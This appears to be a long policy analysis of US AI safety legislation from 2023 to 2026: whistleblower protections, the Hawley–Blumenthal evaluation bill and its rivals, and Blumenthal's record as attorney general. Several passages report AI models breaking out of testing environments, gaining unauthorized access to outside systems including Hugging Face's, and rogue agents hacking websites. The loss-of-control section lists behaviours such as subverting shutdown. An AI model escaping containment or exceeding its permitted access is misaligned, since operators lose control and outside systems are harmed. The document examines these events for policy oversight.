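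OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. AI had not reached that standard by December 2026, nine months before the end of Saunders's three years, but his worry about cyberattacks had begun to look realistic. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). These incidents were not catastrophes, but systems that can do this by accident could probably do more harm if someone directed them to.

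Mitchell declined to forecast, saying she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for a machine. She preferred models built for particular tasks, which are easier to test. She also thought researchers could predict much of a model's behavior from its training data. A model trained on instructions for hacking will probably be able to give them, and researchers could learn more by changing the data and observing the results as models grow. She acknowledged a dispute about whether models can do things that resemble nothing in their data. If they can, researchers who study the data would miss some of the dangers that worried Saunders most.

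Harris told Blumenthal that the date might not matter much. Researchers he had met at conferences, who work on preventing human extinction, wanted the same laws he did: liability, licensing, registration and labels for AI-generated content. Blumenthal agreed, and said that nobody would put off preparing for a pandemic because the last two were a century apart. This is a good reason to start early. But Harris and the researchers have different priorities even though they want the same laws, because labeling a fake video does nothing to stop a system that has escaped its operators.

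### Why voluntary promises might fail

Together, the witnesses made a case against relying on companies' promises. Only employees can check what a company says about safety, and their contracts or fear for their jobs keep them quiet. Competition also rewards the company that releases first. A company can therefore break a promise that becomes expensive to keep without anyone outside finding out in time.

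Outsiders can check a company that lets them in, but the company sets the terms and can change its mind. A few weeks before the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell welcomed this, though neither had seen the details. Toner said its value would depend on the timing and on what the testers could examine. She also wrote that there are no agreed methods for assessing what risks a model poses, which is a problem even for willing companies.

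There was good evidence that contracts kept people quiet. When Saunders resigned, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, stood to lose nearly $2 million. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

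Saunders attached to his testimony an open letter that he and Kokotajlo had signed in June 2024 with 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that employees should use these channels before going public if the channels existed.

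Giving up the agreements removed one threat, but employees are still bound by confidentiality and can still lose their jobs. Toner, for example, was free to testify that internal guardrails were fragile, but not to describe everything that had led her to think so.

On competition, Saunders said that OpenAI often gave customers a product's release date before deciding how much safety work to do. Toner had heard of similar practices across the industry, and of employees at several companies who wanted outside rules to help them slow down. According to a *New York Times* article that Harris attached to his testimony, Google had held back technology similar to ChatGPT. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer was telling executives that the company would go ahead with a chatbot and fast-track approvals. A Microsoft executive wrote to staff that it would be an "absolutely fatal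 error" to worry then about things they could fix later.

Competition reduced the companies' caution but did not end it. The same article also reports that OpenAI's engineers kept postponing GPT-4 because it sometimes produced hate speech and misinformation, and that Google limited its first release.

Harris's own example is weaker. He said that Facebook reduced the number of viral videos in 2018 to make time on its platforms "time well spent", and that TikTok filled the gap, but TikTok may have grown for many other reasons. Harris also told Blumenthal that TikTok had been hiring many of the safety staff its competitors had let go, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the least responsible company wins.

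He was more persuasive about how little a company has to do on safety. He said people at two of the largest technology companies compared regulators to a bear chasing a group of runners. The bear eats only the slowest, so a company can spend just enough on safety to stay ahead of the worst company.

Companies kept many of the promises they made to the White House in 2023, so Harris's conclusion that voluntary self-regulation is "a myth" goes too far. The testimony supports the narrower conclusion that companies are least likely to keep a promise when doing so would delay an important product. Breaking a promise could also do the most damage in those cases.

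The witnesses wanted different laws, and only Harris asked for the license at the center of the framework.

| Witness | Outside checks | Whistleblowers | Liability | License for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Audits of some AI systems, by auditors with a federal license | Protection for reporting dangers that existing law misses | Clearer rules on who is responsible | Not requested |
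| Saunders | Independent tests before and after release, with shared results | Legal protection and a clear person to contact | Not requested | Not requested, though he supported the framework's oversight body |
| Harris | None specified | None specified | Companies liable for their products | Yes, with registration |
| Mitchell | Audits of developers' records, confidential where necessary | Stronger protection and somewhere to get advice | A way for people harmed by AI to seek redress | Not requested |

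John Kennedy asked what good a license would do. Harris compared it to a license to practice law or medicine, which people lose if they violate the profession's code. Kennedy asked what the code for AI should contain, and Harris suggested that systems should be unable to harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice. No general-purpose model could meet that standard all the time, so a regulator would have to decide how many failures to allow.

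Harris also warned the senators about lobbyists. While working on bills in California, he had seen them get legislators to change "shall" to "may" at the last minute, which made requirements optional. He attached statements from ten chief executives in favor of regulation and told Blumenthal that their lobbyists seemed unaware of this support.

### The gap in whistleblower law

The United States has no single law protecting whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger inside an organization. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. An engineer who thinks a new model is dangerous usually can't point to a law the company is breaking, because Congress hasn't passed one.

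Toner said such an employee has to guess whether a safety problem is "enough of a financial issue" for the Securities and Exchange Commission to offer protection. The guess may now be a little easier at Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. A researcher who believes that Anthropic misled investors about safety may be able to use the act, but not one who believes only that a model is dangerous.

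Blumenthal said that a company's failure to develop safety features might be unethical and harmful without being illegal, and that whistleblower laws might therefore not cover an employee who reported it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and would not have to prove it or identify a broken law. The bill covers reports made within the company or to the government, and it would bar companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. Federal employees have been protected under the same wording for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not required a looming catastrophe.

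An OpenAI model broke out of a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an OpenAI engineer had warned a federal agency in early 2026, before this happened, that a model might break out, it is unclear whether existing federal law would have stopped OpenAI from punishing the engineer. Grassley's bill would probably have protected the engineer if the warning was specific enough. California's 2025 law on advanced AI might not have, because it protects such warnings only when the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also narrowed which workers the law protects.

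Mitchell raised a problem that even a good law would not solve. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a company can punish a whistleblower and claim another motive. She called existing protections "virtually meaningless" because of this. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Under Grassley's bill, an employee would still have to connect the dismissal to the warning.

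The bill also wouldn't specify whom employees should call. Saunders wanted a contact in government who understood the technology and could act on a report. Mitchell wanted an agency that would answer hypothetical questions, because an employee who gets the rules wrong may face the company's lawyers alone.

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential. The amendment also covers contractors, who do much of the industry's work. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, and Grassley's original bill will expire with this Congress unless it passes first.

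### The resignations of 2026

Safety researchers continued to leave. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at the two companies, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

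Coxon described the companies' priorities from experience, and his account agrees with what Saunders and Toner told the Senate two years earlier. But his warning that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" was a forecast. MPR News quotes no example from him of either company skipping a test or ignoring a warning, so his posts are weaker evidence than Saunders's testimony about security flaws.

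Neither company commented immediately. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and both companies had paused some evaluations after their models broke out. Pausing an evaluation sets a company back much less than delaying a product, so the pauses are only weak evidence of whether either company would give up an advantage.

*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. Staff at Anthropic, at least, could evidently criticize the industry in general terms and keep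 their jobs, but it is much harder for them to publish the internal test results that would let outsiders judge whether they are right.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The public can't easily test either statement. Robinson had a close view of what OpenAI told the public about safety, but "broken" is a judgment, and OpenAI didn't say in its reply which releases it had slowed or for how long.

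The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. His posts may well have helped, but the senators also had that summer's rogue AI systems to consider. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley were pressing for a vote on their evaluation bill.

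## From licensing to compulsory testing in the 2025 evaluation bill

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the evaluation bill on September 29, 2025, two years after they proposed licensing AI developers. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to give the federal government whatever it needs to test their models. Developers could not release a model without taking part in the testing program, but they could release one that did poorly on the tests.

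The program in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is meant to give Congress evidence for later rules. Blumenthal said it would keep a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. At the time, the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation and help China. A bill to collect evidence is easier to defend against that criticism than one that requires licenses, which may be one reason the senators chose it.

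### Which models the bill covers

The senators set a compute threshold, which they had not done in 2023. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Anderljung and colleagues had used the same threshold as an example.

A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of what this means. Multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of words or word pieces in the training text, and then by six. For each word piece, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion word pieces of training text, the sum is:

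6 × 1 trillion × 17 trillion = 102 trillion trillion, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶

This model is just over the threshold. If it were trained on 16 trillion word pieces, it would be just under. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would take about a month to train it. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost roughly $140 million.

A model's size alone does not show whether the bill covers it, because many models use only some of their parameters to process each word piece. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, the same training would take about 5 trillion trillion operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

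The rule of thumb also leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, and the senators did not say whether those count. Suppose a company takes an open model that took 90 trillion trillion operations to train and adds another 20 trillion trillion. The total exceeds the threshold, but the company could argue that its own training does not. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, has the same threshold but closes this gap by counting the original training and any later changes together.

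To change the threshold, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. This protects small companies from an official who wants to regulate everyone, but it also means the threshold would probably go out of date as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act has a different weakness, because a Commerce Department official could raise its threshold without asking Congress but could not lower it.

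The duties fall on any "person" who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. In 2023 the senators wrote only about companies. A university can be a person in law, so a university lab that retrains a very large open model for virus research might now have to take part. Read literally, "owns" could cover a hospital that has downloaded a copy, though I doubt the senators meant that.

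### Taking part without having to pass

A developer would have to participate in the program and hand over the materials the energy secretary needs for it. These could include the model's code, its training data, the software that runs it and its weights, the parameter values it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. Its red teams would try to get around each model's safeguards, with skills comparable to a sophisticated attacker's. Where feasible, outside experts would make their own assessments. The department would then send the developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures it had found.

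The one-sentence rule on release bars anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with the two duties. It does not mention test results.

Suppose a company joins the program and hands over the weights of a model it has trained, and the government's testers find that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The department would report this to the company and recommend precautions. The company would already have complied with the law, so it could release the model the next day. The energy secretary could warn Congress or the president, but the bill would give no one the power to stop the release.

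The bill does not require the department to finish its tests, or even start them, before a developer releases a model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described developers submitting their models for government testing before putting them on the market, and Axios reported that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. Neither outlet wrote that a model must pass the tests, but a reader could easily get that mistaken impression.

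The department could still delay a release, because it would decide what to request and a developer could not release its model until it had complied. A worried official might keep asking for more training data. But the developer could object that the request was unnecessary, and once it had complied, the official would have no grounds for holding up the release.

The bill is a form of registration with compulsory inspection. It is weaker than the 2023 framework in one important way, since "licensing" at least implied a power to refuse. It is stronger in that the senators now wanted the government to test the models itself, rather than have developers maintain their own testing programs.

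A bad report might also affect a developer's decision through the risk of lawsuits. A company that released a model after federal testers warned it about a virus could hardly claim it did not foresee the harm. But the testing would be classified, so the victims might never learn of the warning.

### What became of the license

Licensing remains in the bill as part of a plan that the energy secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days of enactment and update every year. Based on the test results, the secretary would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, "licensing requirements" and ways to organize oversight. The secretary would also have to propose automated monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing, and advise whether the work needs a new agency.

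Taken literally, this requires the secretary to recommend some kind of license. But a secretary who disliked the idea could recommend a very weak one, and Congress would not have to vote on the recommendation.

A separate, continuing task of the program would be to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The senators defined this as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. They were not recommending a takeover of OpenAI, but nationalization is a drastic option to include in a bill whose main sponsor is a Republican.

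If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the department would have to set up the program by May 30, and the plan would be due on February 24, 2028. If the department took all the time allowed, it would base its first recommendations on about nine months of testing. Congress would then have to pass a second law to create a license, more than four years after the framework. The program would end in March 2034 unless Congress renewed it.

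There is a good case for learning from lighter rules first, as Carpenter and Ezell had suggested. But AI companies would keep releasing models while the government learned. If a very dangerous one appeared in the first year, the department could study it closely but would have no power to act on it.

### When an ordinary fault counts as a loss of control

The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the senators defined by listing seven behaviors. The list includes plainly alarming behaviors, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism, but also less obviously alarming ones, such as behaving contrary to instructions, deviating from the operators' rules, or operating beyond the scope they intended.

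If a store tells its chatbot never to offer discounts and the chatbot gives a pleading customer $5 off, the incident fits the bill's definition of loss of control because the chatbot has deviated from a rule set by its operators. The store could fix the problem in minutes, however, whereas loss of control ordinarily means that the operators cannot readily stop or correct the system.

On the plain wording, ordinary faults count, because the senators joined the seven items with "or" and attached the condition "so as to be harmful to humanity" only to the last. A lawyer might argue that because the seventh item covers behavior that is "otherwise" unpredictable in this way, a similar standard applies to the other six.

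The definition would have little direct effect on developers, because the bill has no penalty for causing an incident, but it would make the test data less informative. Every chatbot occasionally breaks a rule, so every model would be almost certain to have a loss-of-control scenario, and that likelihood would not distinguish the generous store assistant from a system that disables its off switch. The testers could solve this by also recording how serious each incident is. The definition would do more harm if Congress later copied it into the conditions for a license.

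Adverse incidents also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. A red team can find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but not how many people will lose their jobs, because that depends on the model's price and how employers use it.

Testing would be hard even with a better definition. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out in comments on OpenAI's June 2026 plan that there were no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy would face the same problem.

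### Models used only inside the company

The senators defined deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use a new model internally indefinitely without breaking the ban, even if it refused to let the government test the model.

A developer that refused would still break the duty to take part, which begins when it takes steps to start a training run. It would face a fine unless it could show that the model was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That would be difficult if the model wrote software that the developer sold nationwide, but easier if it was a research experiment.

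This gap became more important in the summer of 2026, when models broke out of testing environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban on deployment would not have covered those tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 that AI companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models. They asked for compulsory evaluation before models are deployed "both internally and externally". The evaluation bill also does not require incidents to be reported, so the government might learn of a breakout only if it asked.

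The definition of deployment is also too broad because it includes giving access to someone outside the company, even an independent laboratory testing the model. A company that had not yet joined the program could be fined for taking this sensible precaution. Obernolte and Trahan avoided this by exempting access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model.

### A fine of $1 million a day

Anyone who broke either rule would pay at least $1 million a day. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. A full year of minimum fines would cost the company about two days' revenue.

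The senators set a minimum fine of $1 million a day but no maximum. A company that wanted to beat a competitor to market by a month could treat the minimum, $30 million, as a business expense, but a court could order a fine large enough to deter it. The senators gave no guidance on how to choose the amount, and they did not say whether the fine was civil or criminal or who would seek it.

For a university lab, however, the minimum penalty would be ruinous, because a single month of missed paperwork could cost more than the whole research project. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum fine but no minimum, so a court could be lenient with a small offender. The evaluation bill would not let a court go below its minimum.

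### The Department of Energy as inspector

The Department of Energy is a reasonable choice to run the tests because its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, own some of the world's fastest computers and employ scientists with security clearances. Its nuclear weapons agency had already tested Anthropic's models, at the company's invitation, to see if they could help someone build a bomb. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

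The department's experience is less relevant to AI systems that deceive their operators. An aide to Cantwell's committee suggested that national security experts should test for weapons, while outside testers might be better at finding deception or attempts to escape, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The evaluation bill allows outside assessments only "to the extent feasible".

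A bigger problem is that the bill authorizes no money for the program, even though Blumenthal warned in 2023 about underfunded agencies. The department would have to take staff from other work or wait for Congress to fund the program separately.

The program would also lack the independence that the senators wanted in 2023. The president can fire the energy secretary at will, and in September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A secretary who shared that view could run a token program, because the bill requires testing but sets no minimum number of tests and no standard for their quality.

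Supporters can argue that classified testing is necessary, because a published report on how a model helped make a virus might help someone else make one. But secrecy would make it hard for the public to tell a thorough program from a token one. A company with an alarming report could truthfully advertise that its model had been through federal testing. The senators could have required a public summary with the dangerous details removed. OpenAI's plan would make developers publish the findings.

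The strongest security objection is that if the department collected the weights from every leading developer, a spy could steal the most capable American models by breaking into one place. In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft software to get into a small number of the department's systems, including some at the nuclear weapons agency. The bill has no security standard for the weights the government would hold.

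But the weights may not be safe with the companies either. Saunders had told Blumenthal that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. The department could also reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' own computers, since the senators let it request weights but did not require it to keep copies. I think this is better for most tests, but those that involve nuclear secrets should be run in a secure government laboratory.

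Developers may worry about the government itself, because they would have to give their code, data and weights to a department that was also drawing up options for nationalizing them. Existing law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but the evaluation bill does not limit what else the government could do with the materials.

The most common political objection is that regulation slows American companies down. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", as Solender reported. The objection is weaker against the evaluation bill than against a license, because a developer that cooperates does not have to wait for the evaluation results. But letting developers proceed without the results also makes the bill weak protection against a catastrophe.

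### The letter of September 2026

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, in a letter that Solender quoted. They wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The incidents are good evidence that companies cannot always control their models, and compulsory testing might have revealed the problem earlier. They are also a good argument for a stronger bill, because some of the models that went wrong were still being tested internally by their developers, where the ban on deployment would not apply. Even if federal testers had found that a model was likely to break into other computers, the developer could still have released it.

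The Senate had sent the bill to the Commerce Committee a year earlier. Neither sponsor sat on that committee, and its chair, Ted Cruz, had blocked their Section 230 bill in 2023. Roll Call reported that Hawley's support for new AI rules also put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election. The bill was still waiting for a vote in December.

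### The rival proposals

By then the evaluation bill had a good deal of competition. The table compares it with four other federal proposals from 2026.

| Proposal | Testing | Power to block release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | The Department of Energy tests models above 10²⁶ operations | None, if the developer takes part | No preemption clause |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence monitors and reviews advanced models | Yes; developers need approval before public release | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary |
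| Thune–Klobuchar talks | Klobuchar wants government experts to test models; who would run the tests is in dispute | Yes, but companies could go to court | Overrides state laws on certain risks |
| Obernolte–Trahan FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organizations assess the largest developers | Yes, by temporary order in an emergency | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
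| Cantwell framework | Government and outside testers check models continuously against federal standards | Undecided | Not discussed |

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further than Blumenthal has. Developers would have to submit a plan before building an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Development of advanced AI would stop until a new department had written its rules. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they also propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break it and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

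Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence closely resembles the one in the evaluation bill. Both refer to AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" certain abilities. But Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a study, and their definition requires three characteristics together, while Sanders and Casar would ban a system that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks.

They would also ban any system with a "precursor" of superintelligence, such as the ability to greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out that the sponsors had said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have. Supporters might welcome that, but it makes the bill very hard to pass. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen.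 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Casar has since talked about a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors rather than AI developers. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private organization to assess their safety measures, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to what Gary Marcus asked for in 2023. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the model to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

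The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Renewing a final order would require a new finding of danger. The government would have to justify each order, and the developer could appeal to the courts. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

This power could stop a release, and it covers the internal models that the evaluation bill largely misses. Developers would not have to wait for permission in ordinary cases, which answers some of the objections to a license. Its weakness is the word "imminent", because a model that might help terrorists make a virus in a year's time may not meet that test. By the time it did, copies of an open model would have spread widely. The inspectors would also depend on fees from the companies they inspect, although the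 government could revoke the license of an inspector that lost its independence.

The talks among Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar might produce a stronger veto. But in September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, though their bill was still the most likely to move that year. According to Stan, Cruz had already canceled a committee meeting on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

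### State laws as the price of a federal one

Which of these proposals survives may depend on the dispute over whether federal law should preempt state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own safety laws for advanced AI. Developers would prefer one set of rules, and many Republicans want a federal law to replace the states' laws. Many Democrats fear giving up strong state laws for a weak federal one.

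Under the FRONTIER Act, California could no longer make developers publish safety plans or report incidents involving catastrophic risk. It could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply its general laws to AI companies. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The summary of the July bill includes no such limit. The provision under discussion in the Senate would cover state laws on particular dangers, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, Rozen reported.

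The evaluation bill has no preemption clause, so states could keep their laws unless one directly conflicted with the federal program, for example by forbidding developers to share their weights with the government. This should please Democrats, and it suits Hawley and Blumenthal, who are both former state attorneys general. But it leaves the two senators with little to offer Republicans who will accept federal testing only in exchange for overriding the states.

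*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act unacceptable because of its preemption clause. It also quoted Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, who predicted no compromise unless Cantwell got serious about overriding state laws. Cantwell's framework did not address preemption, which may have been sensible before an election but only postpones the argument.

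### Prospects in the next Congress

The evaluation bill has almost no chance of passing before this Congress ends. In October, Hashim and Irwin expected none of the rival proposals to pass in 2026 either. If Hawley and Blumenthal try again in the new Congress, they will still need support from a few more Republicans.

The committee should be friendlier to the bill under Cantwell, who is in line to replace Cruz as chair and already wants compulsory federal testing with help from the national laboratories. She also wants developers to report safety incidents, which the evaluation bill would not require. But because she has her own plan, she has little reason to give priority to someone else's. The evaluation program's best chance is probably as part of a larger bill from her committee, with the Commerce Department writing the standards and the Department of Energy running the most sensitive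 tests.

Such a bill would also have to specify what happens when a model fails. Cantwell's aide said the penalties would be negotiated and might be civil or criminal, according to Roll Call. The Senate negotiators were already discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, so Blumenthal could ask for one without reviving the whole licensing system. Republicans would probably want preemption in return, and he would then have to decide whether that power was worth losing state laws that can already be enforced.

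## What his consumer-protection record explains about his approach to catastrophic risk

One explanation for Blumenthal's AI policy is habit. He spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, and then much of his time in the Senate, pursuing companies that he believed had harmed the public, and he may be treating AI companies the same way. His main cases, several of which went badly for him, support part of this explanation.

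### Tobacco

In 1996, Blumenthal sued the tobacco companies to recover what Connecticut had spent treating sick smokers. Smokers had been suing for decades, but according to Levy (1997), in *Tobacco Medicaid Litigation*, none had received any damages in 40 years. Because the state was suing over hospital bills it had paid, a jury could not hold the choice to smoke against it, as it could with a smoker.

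The tobacco companies went to federal court to stop Blumenthal before he could sue. In *Philip Morris Inc. v. Blumenthal*, Judge Dorsey dismissed their case under rules that limit how far federal courts can interfere with state courts.

In November 1998, Connecticut joined other states in a $206 billion settlement with the tobacco companies. Its share was $3.5 billion, which officials expected to grow to $5.5 billion over 25 years with inflation, according to Scarponi (1998) in *State Joins National Tobacco Pact; Connecticut To Get $3.5 Billion*. The companies agreed to stop advertising on billboards and buses and not to target teenagers. Blumenthal, whom *The Tobacco Settlement* names among the lead attorneys general, said that fighting on alone would have taken at least five more years. Individuals could still sue the companies, which a failed 1997 deal would have prevented.

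The American Lung Association mistrusted the settlement and feared loopholes. Levy, who worked at the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to the lawsuits themselves. He argued that the states were taking money from an industry because it had money, and that Florida had passed a law stripping the companies of their usual defenses. This is a good objection to Florida's law, but it is harder to assess for Connecticut, which settled before a jury could decide whether Blumenthal had proved his case.

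The settlement also gave him rules to enforce. In 2005 he joined eight other states in suing R. J. Reynolds for advertising its Eclipse cigarettes as less dangerous than other brands. A Vermont judge ruled in 2010 that the advertisements were deceptive because the company lacked scientific evidence for the claim (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Applauds Court Decision Finding RJR Deceived Consumers About Health Risks*, 2010). By that reasoning, a state could sue an AI company that advertised a model as safe without tests to support the claim, even if the model had not yet hurt anyone.

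### Microsoft

In 1998, Connecticut and other states joined the Justice Department in suing Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. The department agreed to settle in November 2001. Himes (2001), who had helped negotiate for the states, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that nine states had accepted the revised terms, but Connecticut, eight other states and the District of Columbia had refused.

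Blumenthal and the other holdouts thought the settlement was too lenient. They complained that Microsoft could still retaliate against computer makers that chose competing software, and that the states would have few ways to enforce the order, according to eWeek's *Nine States Go Separate Way*. They asked the court for tougher remedies.

In 2002 the judge upheld most of the settlement and rejected nearly all of the states' proposals, Bekker (2002) reported. Connecticut decided not to appeal. Microsoft agreed to pay Connecticut and six other states $25 million for legal fees and $3.6 million for enforcement.

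Blumenthal made a similar complaint about the White House's AI commitments in 2023, calling them unspecific and unenforceable. By then his relationship with Microsoft had changed a good deal. Its president, Brad Smith, came closer than any other witness to endorsing his licensing plan.

### Child-safety promises from MySpace and Facebook

In 2008, Blumenthal and other attorneys general tried persuasion, negotiating child-safety agreements with the two largest social networks. No court judgment backed either agreement.

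MySpace was the first to reach an agreement, in January, with 49 states and the District of Columbia. It promised to set up a task force on verifying users' ages and identities, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Announces Nationwide Agreement with MySpace to Boost Social Networking Safety* (2008). Blumenthal said parents remained the first line of defense, The Newtown Bee reported.

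Facebook followed in May with more than 40 safeguards. It would ban convicted sex offenders and make it harder for older users to search for people under 18, according to The Washington Times (2008). The agreement signed by Facebook and state attorneys general (2008) contained some precise promises, including a 24-hour hotline for police and a report within 72 hours on any complaint from an attorney general. Blumenthal told Government Technology that the "ultimate goal" was age and identity verification.

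The task force undermined that goal. It had 29 members from businesses, nonprofit groups and universities, according to the Berkman Center's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report on Enhancing Child Safety*. Education Week's *Internet Fears Seen as Overblown* (2009) reported that in January 2009 the task force dismissed the prospects for age-verification technology and played down the threat from predators on social networks. It found that the teenagers in actual cases were typically willing participants already at risk because of trouble at home, drug use or other problems.

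Blumenthal helped create the task force but rejected its report. He said it relied on outdated research and that the "harsh reality" of children solicited online "defies the statistical academic research", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Statistics?*. The blog replied that tragic things happen every day, and that officials need to know how common they are before deciding how much public money to spend preventing them. *The Battle over Child Safety on the Internet* (Lewis, 2009) found the report remarkably thorough and challenged Blumenthal to show his evidence.

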